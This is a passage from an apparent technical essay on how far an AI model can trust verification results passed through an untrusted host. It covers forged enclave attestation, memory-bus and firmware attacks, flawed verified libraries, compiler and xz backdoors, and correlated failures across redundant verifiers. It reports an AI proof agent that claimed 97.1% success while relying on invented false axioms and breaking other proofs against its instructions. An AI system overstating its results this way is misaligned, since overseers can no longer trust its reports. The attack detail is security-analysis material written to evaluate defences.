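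An auditor who also has the signed statement can catch this lie by checking the Ed25519 signature or comparing the date with today's. A careful host would therefore show the auditor a different record, in which the model reads a genuine statement with today's date and a correct verdict. The host would use the forged report to claim that this record came from an enclave holding the model, the serving software and the verifier, while the model actually runs on an ordinary server and reads the false date. The auditor can't discover this by repeating the signature check, because the statement in the auditor's copy is genuine.

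Releasing the weights' decryption key only to approved enclaves fails in the same way. The host forges a report that names its own public key, receives the decryption key from the developer's server and can then run unprotected copies of the model. The model would then be wrong to conclude that its weights are decrypted only in approved enclaves, and no change in its context or weights would reveal the error.

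The host can buy a second-hand server with a suitable processor, extract its key at home and use that key to sign reports for machines in a well-guarded data centre. It doesn't have to open the server that supposedly runs the model, so the data centre's guards and cameras don't help unless the relying party also checks which processor signed the report.

### Attacks without physical access

Some recent attacks on AMD's enclaves need only software. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one from ETH Zurich that worked every time. The start-up firmware, which the cloud provider controls, leaves part of the processor's internal memory routing unlocked. The provider can then read and change protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. AMD's threat model already treated this firmware as untrusted,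 so AMD issued updates.

XCA's *Mior* (September 2026) describes another attack on the same routing system. The attack also produces valid reports for false contents. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret seed from which AMD's third-generation server processors derive the key that signs their reports. Because that key depends on the seed and the firmware version, somebody with the seed can also compute the keys for later versions, so a firmware update would not lock them out.

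### Which replies help against whom

Hardware safeguards make no difference against two of the four adversaries described earlier. An outsider who only writes messages can't reach the hardware, and a developer who controls the weights can train the model to accept any verdict, however secure the machine is. The table covers the other two.

| Reply | Against a compromised tool supplier | Against a dishonest host |
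|---|---|---|
| Revoking keys and updating firmware | Works once somebody finds the flaw or the leaked key | Same, but no update repairs the memory encryption in current servers |
| Memory encryption with integrity and freshness | Would stop replayed data and dropped writes | Same, but requires new processors |
| Proof of location | Works if the supplier rents its machines from somebody trustworthy | Works only if somebody else runs the data centre |
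| Sealed enclosures | Work if somebody independent checks the seals | Same, but practical only for small programs |
| Inspection by outsiders | Finds interposers still in place, but not keys already taken | Same |
| Hardware run by a third party | Works unless the supplier and the operator cooperate | Works unless the host and the operator cooperate |

### Revocation and updates

When Intel learns that a processor's key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate, and relying parties who check the revocation list will reject later reports. But somebody has to notice the leak first, and forged reports look like those of the original machine. KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. Revocation also can't recover decrypted weights that a host has already obtained.

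Updates can fix many software flaws. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, one of which let the host's software take complete control of a confidential virtual machine. Intel released fixes and planned a *TCB Recovery*, a procedure that lets relying parties check whether a machine has the latest updates. Vendors sometimes also fix flaws they consider out of scope. In December 2025, AMD released firmware updates for an attack that requires physical access, even though it places that attack outside its threat model (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

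The memory-bus attacks are harder to repair because the weakness is in the circuits. Intel has indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing processors. The machine from which they took their key already had the latest updates, so a relying party that required those updates would still have accepted the machine.

### Stronger memory encryption

Some recent Intel servers offer a *cryptographic integrity* mode, which stores a check value with each block of memory. Intel recommends it against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM. It also blocks DDRop's debugging trick, which changes data encrypted under another machine's key. But De Meulemeester and colleagues say that an attacker can still forge the measurement of their own machine. A dropped write leaves the old block and its old check value in place, and because the two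 still match, the check doesn't detect that the block is out of date.

Freshness requires a record of the latest version of every block, and an attacker who can roll back memory could roll back that record too. The usual solution is a tree of counters whose root stays inside the processor. If each 64-byte node holds the counters for eight blocks or eight lower nodes, the tree needs 8 levels for 512 megabytes and 12 for a terabyte. It takes up about a seventh as much memory as the data. The processor may have to check several levels for a single read, which makes the read slower.

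Chuang and colleagues call for more research on encryption that restores the lost protections at server scale. Even if processors with such encryption went on sale tomorrow, relying parties would have to stop accepting reports from older processors, because a host could otherwise use a key from an old machine.

### Proof of location

Attestation identifies the software a machine runs but not where the machine is, which can matter even when nobody has stolen a key. A group led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that, with all seven, an attacker could divert the connection so that the client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing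 system for WhatsApp.

One remedy is to keep a list of processors known to be in a secure place. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a particular data centre. Several blockchain projects began adopting location checks or lists of approved processors after TEE.fail, according to Chuang and colleagues.

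A list of accepted processors stops the attack with the second-hand server, because the relying party rejects keys from processors that aren't on it. It doesn't stop somebody who extracts a key from a listed processor, since they can then use that key from anywhere. The list's protection therefore depends on the physical security of the listed machines and the honesty of whoever maintains the list. If an AI company runs a model in its own data centre, even a perfect proof of location shows only that the machine is in a building belonging to the party under suspicion.

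### Seals and inspections

A seal can show that somebody has opened a server if the host can't replace the seal and someone other than the host examines it. Technicians also open servers for legitimate repairs, such as replacing faulty memory, so each repair would need a witness. A seal applied in the data centre doesn't reveal an interposer fitted during manufacture or shipping.

Banks protect their keys in *hardware security modules*, sealed devices that can erase their contents if someone tries to open them. Unlike a large language model with its graphics processors, a signature verifier needs so little memory that it could run inside one, with no exposed memory bus to tap. The host would still control the shared final step.

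Outside inspectors could search servers for interposers, but they could miss attacks that happen between inspections. DDRop takes minutes to install, and the attack by De Meulemeester and colleagues requires only one brief visit to the machine. With TEE.fail, the attacker can remove the interposer long before the inspectors arrive, because the stolen key keeps working without it. Inspections would have to begin before the machine holds any valuable key and continue for as long as anybody relies on its reports. The inspectors would also need a list of approved processors, or the host could use a key from a machine they have never seen.

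### Somebody else's data centre

In October 2026 Intel and AMD still excluded attacks like DDRop, whose designers have announced the release of their circuit plans and code. A relying party therefore needs a reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the machine, and the most practical one is that the host doesn't own it. If an AI company rents servers from an independent cloud provider, the company chooses the software but can't open the servers. It would need help from the provider, or from one of the provider's employees, to attack the memory bus. *TEE Anchor* similarly argues that an attacker would find it harder to attach a device in a tightly guarded data centre.

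This arrangement still requires trusting somebody with physical access, and several large cloud providers own shares in the AI companies that rent from them. The provider also controls the start-up firmware, so it could use an attack like Fabricked on a machine without the latest updates. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention technicians, contractors, suppliers and law enforcement among the people who might get to a server, and a dishonest host would have to persuade only one of them.

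## What does an independent audit of the verifier's code establish?

An attestation report identifies a program only by its hash, so an uncompromised enclave may still be running a verifier with a serious mistake in it. An AI company could ask outside experts to audit the verifier and then publish their report. Auditors mostly read *source code*, the text that programmers write. A program called a *compiler* turns the source into a *binary*, the instructions that a processor carries out. Three things have to be true before the restarted model can rely on the word "valid".

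| Claim | Evidence for it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The source code checks signatures correctly | Expert review, tests, machine-checked proof | Whether anybody built the binary from this source |
| The binary came from that source | Reproducible builds, diverse double-compiling | Whether the host runs this binary |
| That binary produced this verdict | Attestation, if the enclave holds | Whether the model reads the same verdict |

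An audit alone supports only the claim that the source is correct.

### Review, tests and proofs

A reviewer compares the code with the specification and can notice that a required step is missing. In 2026 RustSec, a database of vulnerabilities in software written in the Rust language, listed a crude mistake in the library bsv-rs, whose signature check returned "true" for every token and every key. Reviewers are less reliable with optimised arithmetic, where an incorrect carry is hard to spot.

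*Test vectors*, the inputs and outputs used in known-answer tests, exercise the real binary on a real processor, including parts that a reviewer never reads, but they cover very few inputs. *JLSEC-2026-695* (2026), an advisory in the Julia programming language's security database, describes an error in wolfSSL's code for X25519, a key-exchange method that uses the same prime $p$ as Ed25519. The code failed to clear the top bit at the end of a calculation, so the result was not always fully reduced modulo $p$. If an error of this kind affected one input in $2^{60}$, a billion random tests would have about a one in a billion chance of finding it, but an attacker who has read the code may be able to construct an input that triggers it.

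A machine-checked proof covers every input. The developer writes a mathematical description of what the program should do, and a proof checker confirms each step of an argument that the code always does it. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports an error found this way in a Rust version of the hash function SHA-3. The output was correct when a caller requested all of it at once, but a few bytes were wrong when a caller requested it in pieces and one piece began partway through a 64-bit word. Tests that request the whole output at once would never find this error. The AI agent writing the proof could not complete it for calls that split the output this way, and it drafted a bug report with a one-line fix.

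### What a proof about an Ed25519 verifier covers

HACL\* is a cryptographic library that researchers at Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University wrote in F\*, a language for programs with proofs. A tool called KaRaMeL translates most of it into C, and both Firefox and Linux use the result. The theorem about its Ed25519 verifier is that for every 32-byte public key $A$, every message $M$ up to a maximum length and every 64-byte signature $\sigma$,

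$$\text{code}(A, M, \sigma) = \text{spec}(A, M, \sigma).$$

Here $\text{spec}$ is a short program that follows RFC 8032 directly, using whole numbers of any size. The real code splits each number into pieces that fit a processor and uses precomputed tables. The proof shows that these shortcuts never change the answer. It also shows that the code never reads or writes outside its own memory, so a malformed signature can't give an attacker control of the verifier.

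The theorem doesn't show that Ed25519 signatures are hard to forge or that $A$ belongs to the time service. It also doesn't show that the specification matches the RFC, which people have to check by reading and testing. The RFC permits two forms of the test, and whoever writes the specification must choose one, so two libraries with complete proofs can give different results for the same signature.

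Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, adds that users have to trust F\*, KaRaMeL, the C compiler and any system libraries. Bhargavan helped create HACL\* and now works at Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography. By his account, HACL\* turns 245,000 lines of F\* into 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, and also includes 1,800 lines of C without proofs. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found errors in the 1,800 lines, for instance on kinds of computer the developers had not tested.

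Other projects leave different parts unproven. The code generator fiat-crypto produces proven code for arithmetic modulo $p$, which covers the 3,000 multiplications of an Ed25519 check but not the hash or the final comparison. Amazon's s2n-bignum has proofs about the machine instructions, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted for those functions, but the proofs rely on a model of what each processor instruction does.

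### Defects in a library with proofs

In the conference talk *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, Bhargavan presented Cryspen's Rust library libcrux as containing a formally verified implementation of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ML-KEM is a way to agree on encryption keys, and ML-DSA is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in code without proofs, and four were in the specifications and proofs. The table lists five of them.

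| Defect | Where it lay relative to the proofs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute for a missing processor instruction corrupted SHA-3 hashes | Platform code without a proof | Wrong keys and signatures on some ARM computers |
| Ed25519 key generation altered the random seed before hashing it | A wrapper around HACL\* code, without a proof | 251 random bits instead of 256, no effect on checking |
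| The ML-DSA verifier compared part of the signature with a limit about twice too large | A module that the build exempted from proof | Accepts some signatures that the standard rejects |
| A specification of multiplication computed $x^2$ instead of $xy$ | In the specification | Proofs rest on false statements, but the running code is correct |
| A lemma claimed that 12-bit values fit into one bit | In a proof that the build did not check | The documentation listed the proof as complete |

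The details come from Symbolic Software, the consultancy where Kobeissi works, which now calls Cryspen "CE Labs" in its posts. Its *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reports that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda discovered the hash error in November 2025, when the same seed gave different keys on two computers. Testing on both machines revealed an error that a proof about the main code could not have found.

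The signature format reduced the effect of the wrong limit in the ML-DSA verifier. In the smallest version of the scheme, according to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), values had to stay below 130,994, but the code compared them with 262,066. The format can't represent anything above 131,072, so the check never rejected a signature, but a dishonest signer could exceed the correct limit by at most 78. The error entered the code in January 2025, and Cryspen corrected it in March 2026.

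A more serious advisory, RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026), describes a flaw in the same verifier on common Intel and AMD processors, which RustSec rates "High". An attacker who generated a malicious key could get the verifier to accept an invalid signature under that key. The flaw would matter little in the running example, because an attacker who can get the model to accept their key can sign a false date with it anyway.

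Bhargavan replied to the first findings on 12 February 2026. He called the hash error his own mistake, in a part of the code that his test machines never ran, and placed the Ed25519 error in an unverified wrapper. He promised more precise documentation but maintained that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) responded by reporting three errors in the specifications and proofs of ML-KEM, including the one about 12-bit values. Bhargavan's claim holds if "code" means the program that runs, because the running code was correct in both places where the specification was wrong. But a user who relied on those proofs had less assurance than Cryspen's documentation promised. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked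 the slower proofs.

Cryspen corrected the Ed25519 error and credited Kobeissi in its advisory *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026). The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but wrote that the two projects differ in how clearly they document the limits and whether they run the proofs automatically. Amazon states in its description, copied at Ecosyste.ms, that only some algorithms have proofs, and only on certain platforms.

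A dishonest programmer could also exploit the proof tools. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) examines hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F\*. Programmers can add an "assume" instruction, which does nothing when the program runs but makes the proof checker accept a statement as fact. If that statement is false, the checker can prove anything. As a demonstration, Symbolic Software wrote an Ed25519 key function with a deliberate error and a false assumption that hid it. The function still produced working signatures, and F\* reported that all its conditions held. The firm didn't find this error in libcrux. A reviewer could spot the assumption by searching for the keyword, so somebody has to read the proofs as well as run them.

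Proofs are still useful. Bhargavan's talk credits Cryspen's proof work with uncovering KyberSlash, a timing weakness in several widely used libraries that had no proofs.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

Even a perfect proof about the source code doesn't cover a binary built with a malicious compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how to make such a compiler without leaving a trace in any source code. The method relies on the C compiler being written in C, so each version compiles the next.

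1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it recognises the login program and makes the resulting binary accept a secret password. Anybody who reads the compiler's source can see this.
2. The attacker adds code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts all of the attacker's changes into the new binary. This code has to reproduce itself, which programmers know how to do from programs that print their own source.
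3. The attacker compiles this source with an ordinary compiler and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes the changes from the source. Whenever somebody compiles the clean source, the installed compiler puts them back.

Thompson planted the login change in a real compiler. An attacker could use the same method on a signature verifier, so that the comparison of $[S]B$ with $R + [k]A$ succeeds for one chosen statement. The source code of both the verifier and the compiler would pass an audit.

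A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also undo what a programmer intended. RustSec's *Timing variability in `curve25519-dalek`'s `Scalar29::sub`/`Scalar52::sub`* (2024) describes a compiler that inserted a branch into code written to take the same time for every input. Differences in timing can leak a signer's private key, but a verifier handles no secrets, so this problem doesn't affect a date check.

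David A. Wheeler developed a defence against Thompson's attack, *diverse double-compiling*. Let $s$ be the compiler's source and $A$ the suspect binary, which supposedly resulted from compiling $s$ with $A$ itself. The defender picks a different compiler, $T$, and compiles twice:

$$B = T(s), \qquad C = B(s).$$

$B$ contains different instructions from $A$ because $T$ generates code differently. But both should behave as $s$ prescribes and so produce the same output when they compile $s$. $C$ is therefore bit-for-bit identical to $A$ if $A$ has not been tampered with. If $A$ contains Thompson's changes, it will differ from $C$ unless $T$ inserts the same changes.

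Wheeler writes in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, that a match shows that the binary corresponds to its source if "certain other assumptions hold". The compiler must always give the same output for the same input, and the machine that compares the files must be trustworthy. $T$ may have faults, as long as nothing in it responds to $s$ in a way that helps the attacker. Someone still has to read $s$, because a backdoor written openly in the source would pass the test.

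In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list exchange about Wheeler's dissertation, Evron (2009) objected that the problem continues beyond the compiler until one takes something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can include other components. The defender would then also need a different version of those components for the second build, which takes more work the further down one goes.

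### Reproducible builds and public logs

Two people who compile the same source often get different binaries, because compilers record the time or a folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. A *reproducible build* removes these differences and fixes the version of every tool. Several organisations can then build the verifier and compare their hashes with the one in the host's attestation report. If the hashes match, either the binary came from the published source or all the builders used tools with the same hidden change. The GNU Guix project reduces the risk of a hidden change by building a graph of more than 22,000 packages from a 357-byte program that a person can inspect by hand.

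A supplier could still send one customer a special binary. This is harder to hide with a *transparency log*, a public record that the operator can add to but whose past entries nobody can alter without detection. Like a Roughtime server, the log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes and signs the root. In a log with a million entries, 20 hashes are enough to show that a release is included. If auditors accept only binaries in the log, anyone who wants them to accept a special verifier has to publish its hash where others can find it.

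The log helps only if somebody reads the entries and asks where any unfamiliar ones came from. Its users also have to compare the signed roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people. The restarted model can't check any of this unaided. With the common hash function SHA-256, those 20 hashes take 2,560 rounds of computation, 16 times as many as hashing the signed date, and the model would also have to check the root's signature.

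### The xz backdoor

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to two new versions of xz, a compression library that most Linux systems include. A co-maintainer who used the name Jia Tan had put a backdoor into both versions after more than two years of contributing useful patches.

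The malicious program was in the public source repository, disguised as compressed test data. A compression library's tests need damaged and unusual files, so the disguised files attracted no attention. The script that unpacked the program and added it to the library was only in the *release archives*, the packages of source code that Linux distributions download and compile.

On some distributions, the server program for remote logins loads this library. The backdoor intercepted calls to the function that the server uses to check RSA signatures. For ordinary logins, it passed the call to the genuine function, which returned the correct result. If a login attempt contained a command signed with the attacker's own key, the backdoor ran that command. Known-answer tests and tests with altered signatures would not have revealed the backdoor, because it changed the result only for the attacker.

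Most of the evidence discussed so far would not have revealed the backdoor either. Auditors who read the repository would have seen the test files but not the script that activated them. A proof about the compression code would have remained true. Diverse double-compiling would have found nothing, since the compiler had not been tampered with. A reproducible build from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, and a transparency log would have shown that everyone received the same archive from a legitimate maintainer.

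Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script. But such release archives normally contain generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference didn't look suspicious. A distribution that builds directly from the repository avoids the problem, because an attacker has to put everything where reviewers can see it. For the date verifier, an audit report should therefore give the hash of the source that the auditors read, and the reproducible build should start only from that source.

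### What makes an auditor independent

A report of a fault requires little trust, because anyone can look up the line of code and see, for example, whether a limit is too large. The value of a report that finds no faults depends on how hard the auditors looked and whether they were free to report what they saw.

The company that owns the code usually pays for an audit, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be gentle. Outsiders who investigate without payment may have a reason to be harsh. Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits, and after its dispute with Cryspen it released a library that competes with hpke-rs. These interests are a reason for caution about its account of how Cryspen behaved, but not about its technical findings, several of which Cryspen fixed. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) claims that Cryspen blocked the firm's GitHub account, which prevented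 it from submitting a further fix. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work with the company "constructively" and have patience.

Whoever chooses an audit's scope can steer the auditors away from the weak parts. The libcrux errors that reached users were in wrappers, platform code and modules exempt from proof. Auditors who examined only the proven core could have honestly praised the library and missed all of them. An audit for the restarted model would have to cover the program that receives the tool call and the program that formats the verdict, since either could turn "invalid" into "valid".

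Publication rights matter as much. Symbolic Software's review of Telegram's encryption protocol became public in 2026 through litigation. If a company can keep reports private, it can commission several and publish the best. Suppose each auditor has a 50% chance of missing a certain backdoor. A company that privately hires four auditors has a 94% chance ($1 - 0.5^4$) of getting at least one clean report. It can't hide the other reports if it has to announce each audit before the work starts and the auditors may publish whatever they find.

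### How the model learns of an audit

A host can place an audit report in the model's context, complete with the auditors' names and the hash of the binary, but it can also invent the report. If the auditors signed the report, the model needs a verifier to check their signature, and the host can fake the verifier's result as easily as it can fake the one about the date.

An audit report is better evidence if people discussed it widely before the model's training ended. The libcrux dispute, for example, produced papers, advisories, code changes and angry posts from both sides over several months. Such a record would be hard to fake, even for the developer who chooses the training data, as would the public discussion of a company's honesty policy.

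Audit information in a model's training data will usually be out of date because software changes. Bhargavan warns that verified code may lose its guarantees when somebody modifies it. A model trained on a favourable audit from 2025 has no information about the version that a host installed in 2026. If the host writes that it runs the audited version, the model has no other evidence that it does.

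Even if an audit led to the repair of every defect, it would add only as much as tests that catch every defective tool. In the earlier example, such tests raised the model's belief after a "valid" result from 91% to 94%. A host that intends to lie can still leave the audited verifier untouched and ignore its answer.

### A model as its own auditor

The model could also examine the source code itself. Current models are good at reading programs, which requires no long arithmetic, unlike checking a signature. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, used Claude Fable 5 to write a proof for curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for the curve behind Ed25519. The messaging app Signal uses this library. The work took 11.4 hours and cost $467, while the library's original developers reported that their own proof took three people five months.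 This comparison somewhat overstates the AI system's advantage, because the researchers gave it the statements to prove about the library's public functions and a collection of trusted mathematical facts.

An earlier version of the system shows why a model's own report of success isn't enough. It reported proving 97.1% of what was required, but a manual audit found 11 "proofs" that rested on axioms the model had invented, and all but one of these were false for some inputs. In five other cases, a new proof had broken proofs elsewhere in the library. Both were forbidden in the prompt. The model never broke the rule against changing the specification, which an automatic check enforced. Sun and colleagues therefore added automatic checks for the other two problems. The final system accepts only what the automatic checks and the proof checker confirm.

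This is a real advance for an outside auditor with a trustworthy computer. In the running example, though, the proof checker and the automatic checks would run on the host's machines, and their results would pass through the shared final step. The model can still judge the source by reading it, but it can't tell whether the host runs that source. A dishonest host can show the model HACL\*'s genuine, well-audited code and run a different program.

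The model could avoid other people's verifier code by writing its own, but it would still have to trust the host to run it. RFC 8032 contains a complete example in Python, which the model may well be able to reproduce. Thompson warned that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and the model would have created only the verifier. The host supplies the Python interpreter, the operating system and the processor, and it can write "valid" into the context without running the program.

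## When do several verification paths give more assurance than one?

A model that can't tell whether a verifier is honest could send the same check to several verifiers and compare their answers. If it accepts the date only when all of them return "valid", an attacker has to falsify the result on every verification path. How much this helps depends on which steps the paths share, and they all share at least the last one, which puts the answers into the model's context.

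### Independent paths and one shared step

Suppose the restarted model sends the signed date to $k$ verifiers and accepts it only if all $k$ return "valid". If the date is false, each path wrongly returns "valid" with probability $q$. If the paths fail independently, all $k$ do so with probability $q^k$. With $q = 0.1$ and three paths, this is one in a thousand.

The verdicts then pass through the shared final step. Let $c$ be the probability that this step writes "valid" whatever the verifiers answered. The model accepts the false date if the shared step is corrupt, or if it works but every path has failed:

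$$P(\text{deceived}) = c + (1 - c)\,q^k.$$

With $c = 0.05$, $q = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, the risk is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001$, or about 5.1%, and the shared step accounts for 98% of it.

| Number of paths | Risk without a shared step | Risk with a shared step ($c$ = 5%) | Belief after "valid", starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% | 87% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 95% |
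| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% | 95% |

The second path is worth having, but the third lowers the risk by less than a percentage point. Halving $c$ and keeping only two paths lowers the risk to 3.5%, which no number of extra paths could achieve with $c$ at 5%. If only the host can write the date into the context, $c$ and the risk are both close to 1 for any $k$.

The formula also assumes that the paths have nothing else in common. If a tenth of each path's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as an error in a library they all use, the risk before the shared step is about 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

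### The smallest group that can deceive the model

Nobody has measured $q$ or $c$ for a deployed model. Instead of guessing them, an engineer can list every party that controls a step and look for the smallest group that could make the model read "valid" after a false date. In graph theory, this group corresponds to a *minimum cut*, the smallest set of points that interrupts every route between two places in a network. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the size of a minimum cut equals the largest number of routes that share no intermediate point. An additional path therefore helps only if it increases the largest number of routes that share no party.

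Suppose one time service signs the date, three independent suppliers check the signature, and the host passes their verdicts to the model. The three suppliers could deceive the model together, but the host could do it alone, and so could the time service, by signing a false date. The minimum number of parties needed to deceive the model is therefore one, and adding a fourth supplier would not change that.

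An auditor who contacts the three suppliers directly doesn't depend on the host, but the time service alone could still deceive the auditor. If three time services each have to sign the date, the minimum number of parties needed to deceive the auditor rises from one to three.

The count is the number of parties, so three servers that belong to one company count as one. It doesn't reflect how hard each party is to corrupt. Two small suppliers with the same administrator may be easier to corrupt than one well-guarded bank.

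### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers have long tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write the same program, an approach called *N-version programming*. All versions run on the same input, and a voting program takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

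Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. All the students worked in Pascal from the same specification. They received 15 worked examples and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same errors from every version.

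Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results for each input with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

If program $i$ fails on a share $p_i$ of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is $P_0 = \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. The chance that exactly one fails is

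$$P_1 = \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1 - p_j),$$

and two or more fail with probability $1 - P_0 - P_1$. For a million inputs this predicts 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

The students had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for these errors. In their preliminary analysis, every fault shared by several programs appeared in programs from both universities, even though the universities were 3,000 miles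 apart.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. Their main objections were that the experiment's student programmers had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that their own later experiment at UCLA, with six versions in six languages, had produced different results.

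In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one by one. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment that had reported one. The 200 tests only decided which programs could enter the experiment, and the students had already tested their programs by then. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, so it left programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's short one.

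The UCLA researchers counted identical faults in the source code, but a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had found that different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the program, could cause failures on the same input. They found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested for independence. A NASA study, whose team included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and also rejected it.

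The reply is convincing on this point, though neither side had studied professional programmers or large systems. Knight and Leveson's conclusion was also narrower than their critics made it sound. They had never claimed that voting is useless, and in their own figures a majority vote among three versions cut the failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.0001%.

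Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that very reliable programs fail independently. If each of two verifiers wrongly accepts one input in a million, independence predicts one joint error in a trillion inputs. A tester would need several trillion inputs to check this prediction.

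### The experiment repeated with coding agents

AI systems have made it easy to write the same program many times. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million random inputs.

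At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 inputs expected if failures were independent. Shape of Code counted the joint failures within each language and got 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Nearly all of the 429 inputs must therefore have broken programs in all three languages, so changing the language did almost nothing to make programs fail on different inputs. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and the geometry was the problem.

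Majority voting again reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. About two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. If the programs had failed independently, though, the average group would have failed on less than one of the million inputs.

Averages over random inputs also understate the risk to a signature verifier, because an attacker chooses the input and needs only one statement that every version wrongly accepts, however rare such statements are. A host that commissions three verifiers from coding agents is well protected against ordinary accidents, but someone should still read how each one handles the difficult cases.

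### Language models as cross-checkers

A host could also ask several language models to look for errors in the verifier's source code, or to judge whether a tool's answer looks plausible, and take the majority view. This would work best if the models made different mistakes.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choices. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the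 same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If $n$ forecasts are equally noisy and their errors have correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

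$$\frac{1 + (n - 1)\rho}{n}.$$

For three forecasts with $\rho = 0.77$, this is 0.85, so the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

None of these studies is about source code or signatures, and several of the models are old. But a model that judges a verdict needs evidence besides the verdict itself. If three models read the same faked transcript, their agreement shows only that they react to it in the same way.

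### Honest verifiers that disagree

Honest verifiers that use different Ed25519 libraries can disagree about whether a signature is valid, which makes their verdicts harder to compare. One reason is that RFC 8032 allows either the test $[S]B = R + [k]A$ or the same test with both sides multiplied by 8.

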